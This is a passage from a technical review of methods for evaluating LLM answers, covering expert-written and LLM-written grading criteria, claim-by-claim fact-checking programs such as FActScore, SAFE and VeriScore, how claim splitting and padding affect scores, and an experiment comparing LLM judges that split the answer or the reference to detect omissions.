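The choice of bad answers makes this result less convincing. The good answers came from physicians. To create a bad answer, the researchers gave an LLM the question and told it to write an answer that followed the criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer can be fluent and accurate but cover the wrong things, which is the fault that question-specific criteria detect and general ones miss. HealthBench's rubrics also include criteria shared between questions, so the model may have written some bad answers to satisfy the same criteria used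 in the third condition.

The researchers didn't check that the "good" answers were better, either. The physicians' answers averaged 0.37 out of 1 on the physicians' own criteria, and OpenAI says its models outperform doctors on HealthBench. Some of the LLM's answers may have been better than the physicians', despite the instructions the LLM was given.

The planted errors are a fairer test because Farrow and colleagues created them without reference to any criteria. They measured how often the original answer scored higher than the altered one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.50. Question-specific criteria reached 0.61 and generic ones 0.54. This supports Dhole and Agichtein's conclusion that specific criteria work better, but the advantage is small when the bad answer is on topic and has only one error.

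In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues found that specific criteria narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger graders, presumably because the criteria supplied facts the graders would otherwise need. These criteria were unusually well informed because the LLM that wrote them had the research abstract behind each question. Without the criteria that checked specific facts, the result on the hardest errors fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

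### Criteria written by LLMs

Dhole and Agichtein asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, to write criteria for HealthBench questions without giving it any examples. By their measure of similarity, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no close match among the model's, and 56% of the model's had no close match among the physicians'. The model's criteria for the woman in labour were mostly sensible but general. They called for a transfer and listed danger signs, but left out details such as working with the staff at the post while waiting for transport.

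The model also gave some criteria the wrong sign. Five of its ten criteria for that question describe good behaviour but subtract points. For example, an answer loses 5 points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications". An answer that meets all ten criteria gains 17 points and loses 17, so it scores zero. Mistakes like this may help explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.04 with the model's criteria and 0.37 with the physicians' own.

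Examples helped, especially relevant ones. When the prompt included physicians' criteria for 20 similar questions, the share of physicians' criteria without a close match fell to 41%. The correlation between scores from the model's criteria and scores from the physicians' criteria rose from 0.43 to 0.55, compared with 0.47 when the 20 examples were chosen at random. The researchers saw a comparable gain in rubric similarity on ResearchRubrics, a set of criteria for research reports. But the method needs a collection of expert criteria to draw on, and it produced more overlapping criteria.

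A stronger model might write better criteria without examples, but it may still not know what a particular hospital or law firm considers essential. An expert's answer can supply that information.

### DeCE: criteria from an expert's legal answer

*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) presents DeCE, a method that derives criteria from an expert-written answer. The researchers, most of them at the legal information company Thomson Reuters, had 224 questions about US law. Lawyers had written a model answer to each and divided it into required information and helpful extras, such as additional court cases. DeCE uses an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to measure two things.

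For precision, the LLM lists the legal principles, requirements and sources in the AI's answer and checks each against the lawyers' whole answer. For completeness, it turns the required information into yes-or-no criteria and checks whether the AI's answer meets them. In the paper's example, the lawyers' answer supports four of six listed elements, so precision (P) is 0.67, and the AI's answer meets three of four criteria, so completeness (R) is 0.75. The F2 score combines the two and gives more weight to completeness:

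F2 = 5PR / (4P + R) = 5 × 0.67 × 0.75 / (4 × 0.67 + 0.75) = 0.73

To test the method, legal experts rated the precision and completeness of 100 answers by five models. They also gave GPT-4o's answer to each question a single score from 0 to 4. The table shows Pearson's correlation with each set of expert ratings.

| Automatic score | Experts' F2 | Experts' single score |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |
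| One overall LLM score | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.34 |

DeCE does far better than a single LLM score in the first column, which Yu and colleagues emphasise, but worse in the second. Each method agrees best with experts who rated answers in the same way, so the 0.78 doesn't show that DeCE is the better measure of overall quality. Only one expert rated each answer, so there is no measure of agreement between experts to compare these results with.

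In this test, splitting the evaluation improved agreement with the experts on completeness but not on precision. GPTScore, an earlier method run with the same model and the same lawyers' answers, has the LLM give one score for each quality. For completeness, DeCE had a correlation of 0.80 with the experts, compared with 0.56 for GPTScore. For precision, both methods had a correlation of 0.69.

DeCE's precision figures are probably too low in absolute terms. A legal question can have several valid lines of argument, and DeCE counts a correct court case as unsupported if the lawyers' answer doesn't include it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median precision of about 0.42 and a median completeness of nearly 1, but some of its "unsupported" material may have been correct and useful.

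Experts then reviewed all 979 criteria that the LLM had written. They kept 855 (87.3%) as they were, changed 117 (11.95%), rejected 7 and added 20. For example, they broadened a criterion that named two court cases so that it would accept other relevant cases. The experts accepted the list of criteria in full for only 54.5% of the questions, so an evaluator who skips the review would use an imperfect list for nearly half of them. Seeing the LLM's criteria first may also have led the experts to accept some that they wouldn't have written themselves.

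Claude's result is much better than Qwen3-14B's on HealthBench, but the tasks were different. Qwen3-14B had to determine what a good answer should contain, whereas the lawyers had already specified that for Claude.

### What the criteria cost and when they pay off

As in the Harwick example, the cost per answer depends on how many answers share the criteria. Yu and colleagues estimate that a legal expert needs about 45 minutes to evaluate one answer. Suppose the expert costs $150 an hour, more than the $60 assumed for Harwick, and needs two hours to write criteria from scratch. Suppose also that the expert could instead write a model answer in an hour and check the criteria an LLM derives from it in 15 minutes.

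Grading is cheap by comparison. Farrow and colleagues spent $32 grading about 2,200 answers with HealthBench Professional's rubrics, or roughly 0.7 cents per criterion. At that rate, grading an answer on 11 criteria costs about 8 cents.

| Method | Cost per answer, 1 answer | 10 answers to the same question | 1,000 answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads every answer | $112.50 | $112.50 | $112.50 |
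| Expert writes the criteria | $300.08 | $30.08 | $0.38 |
| Expert writes a model answer and checks the LLM's criteria | $187.58 | $18.83 | $0.27 |
| Model answer exists; expert checks the LLM's criteria | $37.58 | $3.83 | $0.12 |

Criteria written from scratch become cheaper than expert reading by the third answer, and criteria based on a new model answer by the second. If a model answer already exists, criteria based on it are cheaper from the start. But an expert who reads every answer can also notice a wrong dose that no criterion mentions. Criteria never save money compared with a single LLM score, which costs a few cents at most for a short answer, so they are worth paying for only if they make the evaluation more accurate or show a developer what to fix.

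Reuse matters even more for a large benchmark. If a physician spent one hour writing the criteria for each HealthBench conversation, the whole set would cost $750,000 at the same rate. That is $15 per answer if developers test ten models and $0.15 if they test a thousand. Careful review adds to the cost. *Xpertbench* (2026) is a ByteDance benchmark that includes legal and medical tasks. LLMs drafted its criteria from experts' reference answers, experts developed the criteria further, and at least one other expert reviewed each set. Senior experts then checked about 30% of the tasks again.

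Once good criteria exist, more grading may add little. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found that six judges were no more reliable than two, and that grading the same answer repeatedly brought no measurable gain. When the researchers removed the official answer from the rubric, reliability fell sharply and again depended on the judge's reasoning effort. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the reference answer and criteria before paying for a stronger judge.

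## Checking facts claim by claim

Fact-checking programs can find errors that the writer of a rubric didn't foresee. They split a text into atomic claims and compare each one with outside evidence.

### From a text to a score

This short biography contains two errors:

> Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre, and won the 1911 prize in Chemistry for discovering uranium. She died in Paris in 1934.

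Most programs would check it in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the atomic claims. The last sentence yields "She died in Paris" and "She died in 1934".
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She died in Paris" becomes "Marie Curie died in Paris".
3. A search tool collects evidence from a fixed source such as Wikipedia, from the web or, for a report with citations, from the pages it cites.
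4. A model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported. Curie died in the French Alps, so the claim about Paris is unsupported.
5. A formula turns the labels into a score.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) popularised this approach. For a text y with a set of atomic claims A and a knowledge source C, its formula is:

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

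The biography makes ten claims: Curie's profession, her place and year of birth, the 1903 prize, her sharing it with Pierre, their marriage, the 1911 prize, the reason for it, and her place and year of death. The reason it gives for the 1911 prize is wrong, because she won it for discovering radium and polonium. In all, eight of the ten claims are supported, so f, the share of supported claims, is 0.8. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals.

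The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these roughly meet the assumptions. Even in biographies, though, some claims matter more than others, and the formula penalizes a wrong year of birth as much as the wrong reason for a Nobel Prize.

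Claims are checked separately because about 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in 2023 mixed supported and unsupported ones. Human checking cost $4 per biography of only 110 to 155 words, so the researchers automated it. They reported an error of less than 2 percentage points in a model's average score, but getting an error that small requires choosing the right version of the program for each model. One version was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and 9.9 for the search-based system PerplexityAI, while another was off by 6.8 and 0.8. Both versions ranked the three systems in the study correctly.

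### SAFE and the choice of K

FActScore gives a biography consisting of one true sentence a perfect 1.0. In 2024, Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their program, SAFE, searches Google instead of Wikipedia and can make up to 13 calls to check one claim, eight to a language model and five to the search engine. They also proposed a score that takes the number of correct claims into account. For S supported and N unsupported claims:

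P = S / (S + N)  
R = min(S / K, 1)  
F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. The Curie biography has a precision (P) of 0.8. With K = 20, its recall (R) is 8/20 = 0.4 and its F1@20 is 0.53. *FactAlign* (2024) asked models for as much detail as possible and used K = 100, which would lower the biography's score to 0.15.

K can also reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A makes 10 claims, all supported, and answer B makes 40, of which 30 are supported.

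| K | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Researchers usually set K to the median or maximum number of claims in the answers they are testing, so adding a few models that write longer answers can change every model's score. K also stays the same for simple and complicated questions.

SAFE's labels matched FActScore's human labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Wei and colleagues rechecked 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE's label correct in 76. But the human annotators had to rely on Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who did the recheck could use the whole web, so some of those 76 results reflect better evidence rather than better judgment. SAFE cost $0.19 per response, compared with $4 for human checking.

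### Faster and cheaper successors

SAFE extracts almost everything, including claims that can't be checked or don't need to be, such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a specific event or state, and skips opinions, advice and fiction. It reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it can replace "she" with a name without a separate rewriting step. Three annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. The setup of the comparison favoured VeriScore, because the annotators had to choose the list with the least unverifiable content and SAFE ran without the step that removes irrelevant claims.

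*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure of factuality. VeriScore's "unsupported" label seldom means that a claim is false. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so an answer about an obscure subject can score badly without containing an error.

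VeriScore is also slow. A typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims takes 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to check them, or 60 in total. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) searches once per sentence, then has a small Llama model extract and label all the claims in one call. The paper reports that this is 6.6 times faster, but its average times, about 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, imply a factor of 4.5. The scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single responses and 0.94 for model averages. These correlations don't measure agreement with human judgments. In the same setting, the small model omitted 15% of VeriScore's claims and gave another 18% a different label.

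*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) saves calls in two other ways. It extracts claims from many sentences at once, and it searches only when the model is unsure whether a claim is true. It then retrieves whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, instead of search-result snippets of about 24 words. The test used 400 responses, averaging 465 words, with human-checked claims. The true average score was 0.792. FaStfact came closest, giving 0.780 and using 5,615 tokens per response. VeriScore gave 0.899 with 22,848 tokens, and SAFE gave 0.960 with 49,622.

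FaStfact's overall error was only 0.012 largely because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It scored biographies 0.155 too high and HelloBench responses 0.115 too low. The average size of the error across the five kinds of text was 0.07. The paper also counts how many claims the annotators removed, added and revised, which suggests that they started from FaStfact's own list. That would bring the human standard closer to FaStfact than to its competitors.

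More recently, in *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to group related claims, run searches only for the doubtful groups and reuse the results. Using the same human labels, they compared it with older programs and with models that make a single call without searching.

| Method | Searches per response | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted as supported |
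|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 0.62 | 66% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 0.65 | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 0.61 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 0.65 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 0.74 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, one call | 0 | 0.71 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call | 0 | 0.72 | 42% |

GPT-4.1 alone had a higher macro-F1 than SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore, although all three also ran on GPT-4.1 and could search. FActScore and VeriScore accepted fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 alone, so they presumably rejected more true ones. The comparison is imperfect because it counts only claims worded similarly to a human-written one, and each method words its claims differently. Still, it suggests that searching for every claim is wasteful. All the methods are far from reliable, since even the best accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

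### How the splitting changes the score

The score depends on the size of the claims as well as on the text. The Curie biography shows how much:

| Unit | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Main statement (birth and profession, first prize, second prize, death) | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Atomic claim | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Atomic claim, plus five trivial ones such as "Marie Curie was born" | 13 of 15 | 0.87 |

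Splitting the text into smaller claims raises the score here because each error causes less of the surrounding text to be counted as wrong. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same program split the text.

Smaller claims don't always make the check more accurate either. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) compared units ranging from a whole document to parts of a sentence, using natural language inference (NLI) models, which decide whether one text implies another. The finest splitting was not always the best, and adding context helped on some datasets but not others.

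Splitting a text into claims can remove a condition that a claim's truth depends on. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if nobody wanted gold jewellery any more. The fact-checking method SAFE extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more, without the condition. Annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted and found 12.7% incomplete, about half of them because of a missing condition. The extracted claims also missed an average of 1.2 relations of time or cause per response.

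To measure the effect on scores, Liu and colleagues had people add the missing context to incomplete claims in a second set of responses, then checked both versions. The label changed for 24.9% of these claims. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted ones rose, so the lost context had made the texts look more accurate than they were. If the same share of incomplete claims changed label in the first set, about 3% of all its labels would change (0.127 × 0.249). That would have little effect on an average score, but it matters to someone who relies on a single claim.

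VeriFact uses three language models to find and repair incomplete claims. On responses chosen because they were hard to split, GPT-4o judged 22.5% of VeriFact's claims incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's. VeriFact's claims also covered 87% of the facts people had extracted, compared with 78% for SAFE's. The repairs need several extra model calls, so unlike the faster methods, VeriFact uses more computation to improve accuracy.

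Splitting can also produce too many claims. Wan and colleagues inspected the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one answer and found 39 extraction failures, most of them repetitive or too vague to check. One answer can't establish a typical rate, but their experiments with FaStfact also suggest that splitting text into small pieces yields too many claims. FaStfact's claim count was closest to the human count when it processed at least 28 sentences at a time, which also made it cheaper to run. A model given only one sentence can't detect that the introduction already made the same point.

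Some evaluators now split sentences into separate claims less often. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) checks whole sentences because splitting them takes much more computation. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to split each sentence. It maps which people, places and things the sentence connects, checks the sentence whole if they form one compact group, and otherwise checks the connections separately. It then searches again only for the parts it couldn't settle. Of the methods tested, ElementCheck had the best average score across five judge models, after an adjustment for how many sentences each method covered. However, checking a sentence whole gives no partial credit, so a long sentence with one wrong date fails.

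### Raising the score with trivial and repeated claims

Adding t true claims to a text changes its precision from S/(S + N) to (S + t)/(S + N + t). Adding ten claims such as "Warsaw is a city" to the Curie biography raises its precision from 0.80 to 0.90 without correcting either of its two errors. The writer can add such claims, or the extractor can create them. SAFE took a sentence praising Longwood House and extracted the claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world.

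F1@K was meant to discourage short answers, but it makes padding more rewarding until the text reaches K supported claims. The five trivial claims in the table above raise the biography's F1@20 from 0.53 to 0.74. Repeating the biography word for word leaves precision at 0.80 but doubles the number of supported claims, so F1@20 rises to 0.80 unless the program removes duplicates. Beyond K supported claims, extra claims don't raise recall, but true ones still raise precision.

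Irrelevant claims cause the same problem in practice. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with five published methods for making it more factual and scored the results with VeriScore. Removing claims irrelevant to the question lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers. One method rewarded the model for any supported claim, relevant or not, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims.

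Amatya and colleagues also found that the evidence source, K and the LLM judge each changed the scores more than any of the training methods did. This seems to conflict with *FactAlign*, which reported little effect from replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. But the scores could still have changed, because a correlation ignores a constant shift and longer answers have more claims of both kinds whatever the source. A developer who compares two models should therefore keep all three settings fixed and shouldn't compare the results with scores from another paper.

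FaStfact tries to remove the reward for padding with a different recall formula:

R = 2 / (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

K′ is the number of claims that human annotators found in that response, and γ sets how steeply the score falls. Extracting too many claims now lowers the score as much as extracting too few. But because K′ comes from the response itself, a biography with one true claim has S = K′ = 1 and gets a perfect score. The formula corrects for the extractor's mistakes but no longer measures whether the answer is complete.

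### What a claim score leaves out

Omissions are the most obvious problem that claim-by-claim checking misses. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. F1@K would count the biography's claims but not detect that this explanation is missing.

VeriFact's benchmark measures completeness with a list of reference facts for each question. One question, written before a 2025 executive order made English the official language of the United States, asks why it is not. Llama 3.1 70B answered that English is the most widely spoken language but has no official status, and gave no reason. The answer's precision was 100% and its recall was 34%.

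Measured recall depends on where the reference facts come from. GPT-4o covered 77% of them when they came from four language models, including GPT-4o itself, and 17% when they came from popular answers on Reddit. The first figure is probably too high, and the second is low partly because no single answer would include everything that several people thought worth mentioning. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares splitting the answer with splitting the reference. Splitting the reference is the better way to find omissions.

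Reasoning is harder to check than single facts because the error can lie in the connection between two true claims. Suppose a report for Harwick council states that Eastmere bought electric buses in 2024 and that its breakdowns fell by a third that year. Both claims are true, but the report omits that Eastmere also doubled its maintenance staff. The report scores 2 out of 2 and still leads the council to credit the buses. If it stated that the buses caused the fall, a program could extract and check that claim, but here the reader infers it. Min and colleagues warn that their method may not suit texts with implicit deception.

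The score doesn't depend on how the text is organized. Once each claim makes sense alone, a well-ordered report gets the same score as the same claims in random order.

### When claim checking is worth the cost

Claim-by-claim checking needs a text with enough facts to check. With GPT-4 as the writer, VeriScore found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and answers about history, but only 0.03 per sentence in stories. The method also needs evidence to check the claims against. A web search can't confirm how many buses Harwick's depot can charge, so the council would have to supply its own records.

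Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to checking short answers. At the prices used earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, FaStfact's 5,615 tokens would cost between 2 and 11 cents and SAFE's 49,622 between 20 cents and $1, depending on how many are output tokens and excluding search fees. A developer who only wants to rank models can use a fast method such as VeriFastScore, since most of its errors on single responses average out over many responses.

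Claim checking is most useful when one false statement could do harm, because a human reviewer can use the labels to decide where to look. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, 10 of them false, and the program misses 36% of the false ones, as EAVer did, and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags about 25 claims, about six of them false. At 41 seconds per claim, the median in *LongEval*, a reviewer needs 17 minutes to check the flagged claims and 2.3 hours to check all 200. At $60 an hour, checking only the flagged claims costs $17, plus the $2.14 estimated earlier for the program to extract and check the claims, while checking all 200 by hand costs $137. The program would still miss about four false claims, so a person has to check every claim if even one error is unacceptable.

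## An experiment on splitting the answer or the reference

An evaluator can find what an answer left out by splitting the reference into claims and looking for each one in the answer. Splitting the answer into claims and checking those can't reveal omissions. Zhang (2026) compared both methods with each other and with a single overall judgment, using the same judge model, inputs and level of detail in the instructions. Every evaluation took one LLM call, unlike the fact-checking programs that search for each claim.

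The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang tested four designs:

- Answer splitting: the judge lists the candidate's claims and checks each against the reference.
- Whole judging: the judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.
- Reference splitting: the judge lists the reference's claims and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
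- Two-way splitting: the judge makes both lists.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran all four designs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the first two.

### Questions and constructed answers

The questions came from three collections. TruthfulQA asks about things that people often get wrong. ASQA contains ambiguous questions, such as who ruled France in 1830, a year with two rulers. A complete answer has to cover every valid reading of the question (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022). QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists, such as which players the Brooklyn Nets drafted (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022).

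Zhang took 200 questions from each dataset and made two candidate answers per question, giving 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was the reference, copied word for word and labelled supported. For TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, usually a common misconception, labelled unsupported. For QAMPARI, it was the first half of the answer list. For ASQA, it was the first half of the specific questions behind the ambiguous one, each followed by its short answer. Zhang labelled both kinds of half-answer partially supported, even though everything in them could be correct.

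### One answer through all four designs

One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. According to the reference, it started on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The candidate gives only the first date.

Answer splitting produces one claim to check, the 1923 date. The reference supports it, and Opus 4.6 labelled the answer supported. Reference splitting produces two claims, and the answer covers only the first, so Opus labelled it partially supported. Judging the answer whole gave the same label, with a note that the date for the arch was missing. Two-way splitting produces both lists, so the judge has to decide whether the supported claim or the missing one determines the label.

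By the measures described earlier, the answer's precision is 1/1 = 1.0 and its recall, or completeness, is 1/2 = 0.5.

The arch will not appear on the list, however finely the judge splits the answer. The judge could still notice the gap because the reference is in its prompt, but language models have been bad at this. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The three models that were also tested on finding inserted lines scored 56.9% lower on average on omissions than on insertions. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped considerably, which fits the paper's explanation that missing text leaves nothing for a model's attention to focus on. These models were from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

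### Which design found the faults

The judges labelled 94% to 100% of the full answers correctly under every design, so nearly all the differences came from the faulty answers. The table shows the share of faulty answers that each judge labelled correctly.

| Faulty answers | Judge | Answer splitting | Whole judging | Reference splitting | Two-way splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, half missing | Opus 4.6 | 56% | 70% | 95% | 80% |
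| | GPT-4.1 | 16% | 47% | 87% | 61% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 13% | 46% | 75% | 52% |
| QAMPARI, half missing | Opus 4.6 | 95% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 91% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| TruthfulQA, wrong | Opus 4.6 | 95% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 96% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 93% | 87% | 92% | 94% |

Over all 400 ASQA rows, whole judging was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate than answer splitting and used fewer tokens. Reference splitting was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate than whole judging but used 28% to 29% more tokens. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, reference splitting did better than whole judging on 84 of the 200 questions and worse on one. GPT-4.1 with answer splitting was at most 58% accurate, while calling every answer supported would have been 50% accurate.

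Omissions were easier to see in QAMPARI, probably because a judge can easily tell that a list of two names is shorter than a list of five. Judging without splitting was already close to perfect there, so splitting the reference gained almost nothing and used 63% to 69% more tokens.

On the misconceptions, splitting the answer worked about as well as judging it whole for Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, and significantly better for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. One false answer was that you have to drive on the right side of the road, while according to the reference it depends on the country. Opus rated this answer partially supported when judging it whole and unsupported when checking the claim itself.

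Two-way splitting did not combine the advantages of answer splitting and reference splitting. With every judge, its detection rate for incomplete ASQA answers was 15 to 26 points lower than that of reference splitting. Zhang's prompt requires both lists of claims but gives no rule for turning them into a label, so a judge may have labeled an answer supported because all its claims were, without considering what it left out. A program could instead apply a fixed rule to the lists, such as never labeling an answer supported if a reference claim is missing, but Zhang did not test this.

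### Wording, output format and output length

The main prompt for whole judging mentions completeness, but the one for answer splitting doesn't. Zhang therefore tried other wordings on 50 ASQA rows, including an answer-splitting prompt that asks for "factual accuracy and completeness". Opus 4.6 scored 78% with all three answer-splitting prompts and 88% to 94% with the three whole-judging prompts. Sonnet 4.6 scored 72% to 76% with answer splitting and 88% with whole judging.

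Output length did not explain the gap either. Zhang capped the output at 128, 256 and 512 tokens, and answer splitting did worse at every cap.

The output format may matter more. Zhang gave judges the whole-judging instructions but had them fill in a form with the field names from answer splitting, such as "supported claims" and "unsupported claims". Zhang told them to list missing points under "unsupported claims" as well.

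| Instructions | Output form | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole judging | Whole judging | 88% | 72% |
| Whole judging | Answer splitting | 80% | 62% |
| Answer splitting | Answer splitting | 78% | 58% |

Zhang points out that the mixed version did not close the gap with whole judging. But changing the form lowered scores by 8 and 10 points, and then switching to the answer-splitting instructions lowered them by only another 2 and 4. The form may therefore account for much of the gap, though it is unclear why, since the judges could still record omissions. Fifty rows are too few to be sure, because 8 points is only four answers.

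### A looser standard reverses the order

Zhang also labelled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each dataset. Zhang's labels matched the constructed ones on all the TruthfulQA and QAMPARI rows, but differed on nine of the 20 ASQA rows. All nine were half-answers, which the experiment counted as incomplete but Zhang considered supported because they were correct. The sample had only ten ASQA half-answers.

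The table shows how many of the 60 rows each judge got right by each set of labels.

| Labels | Judge | Answer splitting | Whole judging | Reference splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Opus 4.6 | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| By hand | Opus 4.6 | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 55 | 53 | 52 |

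Switching to the hand labels moved reference splitting from first to last with every judge, and answer splitting from last to first. The nine disputed rows account for the whole reversal. If a judge called x of them partially supported and the rest supported, the switch changes its score by (9 − x) − x = 9 − 2x, so the more omissions a design noticed, the worse the switch was for its score. Opus with reference splitting lost nine points, so it had called all nine rows partially supported. With answer splitting it gained one, so it had called four of them partially supported.

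Under the hand labels, answer splitting and whole judging are only one or two rows apart. Zhang did the labelling alone and does not claim to have done it without knowing the judges' verdicts. The check can't establish which of the designs people in general would agree with, but it shows that the winner depends on whether "supported" means correct or complete.

Neither meaning fits all nine rows. One user asks when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The candidate gives the right date but omits when Congress passed it, which the user didn't ask. Another user asks when Fortnite is coming to Android. The candidate gives the August 2018 date for Samsung devices but omits the general release in October, which anyone with another phone would need.

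Weighting the reference facts can separate these cases. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have an LLM rate how relevant each fact is to the question and how central to the topic, and combine the ratings into a weight:

weighted recall = total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all reference facts

If the bridge's starting date has a weight of 1 and the arch's date has a weight of 0.25, the answer scores 1/1.25 = 0.8 instead of 0.5. If both Fortnite dates have a weight of 1, that answer stays at 0.5. Assigning the weights requires clear instructions, though. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models grade how serious it would be to leave particular details out of a medical note. Agreement was barely above chance without a written rubric (kappa of 0.18) and much better with one (0.66), although the two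 tests used different pairs of models.

### From constructed answers to long reports

The constructed answers make Zhang's task artificial. Because every complete answer is a copy of the reference, a program that only checked whether the two texts were identical would label every ASQA and QAMPARI row correctly. A real answer can cover the same content in different words, and a judge that looks for omissions may reject it.

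Zhang's test with answers written by Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 suggests that this happens. Reference splitting classified 75% to 78% of the shortened answers as partially supported, but accepted only 19% to 36% of the full ones. Overall accuracy was 49% to 56%, about what a judge would get by labelling every answer partially supported. But the test's own labels were poor. Some of the "full" answers probably omitted part of the reference, and 25 of the 100 "shortened" ones were the full answer with an extra full stop.

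The texts are also far shorter than a report. ASQA's human-written answers average 65 words. In QAMPARI, GPT-4.1's disadvantage from answer splitting grew from zero on questions with five answers to 12 points on questions with ten or more. This suggests the problem may get worse when there is more to cover, although ASQA showed no such trend.

In a test on longer texts, Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered one fact in a medical note and checked whether a judge scored the flawed note below the original. Guessing would succeed in 50% of pairs, with ties counted as half. Eight versions of a single overall judgment succeeded in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. Listing about 39 facts from the consultation and judging whether each was present in the note raised the figure for omissions to 79% on a held-out set. Giving the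 judge a similar list but still asking for one score reached only 63%, so the separate verdicts mattered more than the list.

A version of the coverage check with an extra fact-auditing step correctly ranked only 66% of the pairs with added or altered content, compared with 94% for the best single judgment. An invented finding doesn't reduce coverage, so an evaluator who cares about omissions as well as added or altered content needs two checks.

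Averaging also hides omissions when the reference is long, because one missing fact in 38 lowers recall by less than 3 points. Fox and colleagues therefore flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. This rule caught 21% of the held-out notes with an omission, while a threshold on average coverage caught 8% at the same false-alarm rate. The rule wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes on the full benchmark, but it flagged 22% of real notes in which reviewers had found no errors. Some of those flagged notes may have had omissions that the reviewers missed. An evaluator therefore has to set such thresholds using the kind of text the judge will evaluate.

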